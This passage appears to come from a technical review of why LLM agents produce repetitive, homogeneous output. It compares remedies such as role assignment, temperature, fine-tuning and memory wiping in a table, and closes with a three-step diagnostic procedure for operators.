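Giving agents different roles made repetition worse when every group got the same roles. One set of prompts assigned an explorer to propose ideas, a critic, and a "branch keeper" to stop the group from settling on one answer. With these prompts, conversations moved less far from their starting point in all four models, significantly so in two. Similarity between separate conversations rose by 0.06 to 0.22. The prompts also told all three agents that they were expert AI researchers, so every group had the same subject from the first line. Using the same three personas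 in every conversation, based on Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo, had a similar effect.

Parallel agents are more likely to differ if each gets a different start, and even a trivial difference may be enough. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should give nearly identical conversations, but Phi-4's conversations at that setting were 0.45 apart. Kong and colleagues point out that each run gave its agents new names and identifiers, and a small early difference can grow as agents build on what they have written.

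*Forty Shades of Blue* provides more direct evidence from a test in which the original model received the numbered roles without any training. MoDA's answers were 77 percent further apart than that model's. If the test used the open-ended questions in the table, the roles alone produced a distance of about 0.27, compared with 0.132 for the original model without roles. Numbering the agents would then give a sizeable part of MoDA's benefit with almost no extra work.

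These answers came from single generations, and a number gives an agent no guidance on what to do differently. For longer work, separate sources, personas or first drafts would probably create more lasting differences. Nobody appears to have compared these options in agents that run for weeks.

### Comparing the remedies

Few experiments have withdrawn a remedy and measured variety again, so the last column of this table mostly follows from how each remedy works.

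| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Evidence | Cost | Does the effect survive withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Trained preference | No consistent gain; nonsense at 2 in some models | None | No |
| Mixing in the base model | Trained preference | Modest gains in four of five small models | Running two open models | No |
| Verbalized sampling | Trained preference | Related prompts help but leave a gap | Longer answers | No, except for ideas already stored |
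| Fine-tuning on varied human answers | Trained preference | Near the human level with about 3,000 survey answers | Data and training | Yes, until further training |
| Annotation-anchored training | Trained preference | Closed 56 to 85% of the gap in small models | Training a model from the beginning | Only while the model writes tags |
| MoDA | Trained preference | Large gains, but little when proposing a next paper | Reinforcement learning on an open model | Only while prompts include the roles |
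| Wiping the chat, keeping the files | Self-conditioning | Higher scores on hard problems | Possible loss of useful history | No, a new history builds up |
| Prompt against repetition | Self-conditioning | Small gains in four models, none conclusive alone | A longer prompt | No |
| Varied retrieval | Self-conditioning | No reliable gain | Extra computation | No |
| Avoidance decoding | Self-conditioning | No gain in one small model | Access to the model's internals | No |
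| Different roles or personas for parallel agents | Sameness between agents | More varied answers in single generations | Almost none | No, unless the agents have already diverged |
| Broader, changing sources | Narrow inputs | More varied ideas in single generations; weaker evidence over weeks | Finding and reading the material | Yes if the change fixes the usual sources; otherwise no |

### Finding the cause first

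An operator can narrow down the cause in an afternoon by running three tests on copies of the agent. Each test should label subjects and treatments separately.

1. Repeat the same input. Run the fixed-input test on 20 copies of the agent with their current memory, using an article that they have not seen. If the copies write different things, the model and memory still allow variety, and the operator can go straight to the third test. If they write much the same thing, the sources are not the whole problem.
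2. Clear the memory. Give the same article to 20 copies with an empty memory and the same instructions. If their answers are now more varied, past output was narrowing the agent, and the operator can try wiping the chat history or changing what retrieval returns. If the answers are still alike, the likely causes are the model's trained preference and the fixed instructions. Rewriting the instructions is cheaper than retraining, so it should come first.
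3. Change the sources. Give each of 20 copies with an empty memory a different article, including some that disagree with one another. If both subjects and treatments change, the agent responds to what it reads, and broader sources should help. If only the subjects change, more reading will mostly hide the sameness, and the operator should try verbalized sampling, different roles or another model.

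Twenty copies is a reasonable minimum. If an agent uses its most common treatment 90 percent of the time, the chance of seeing only that treatment is 35 percent with ten copies and 12 percent with twenty.
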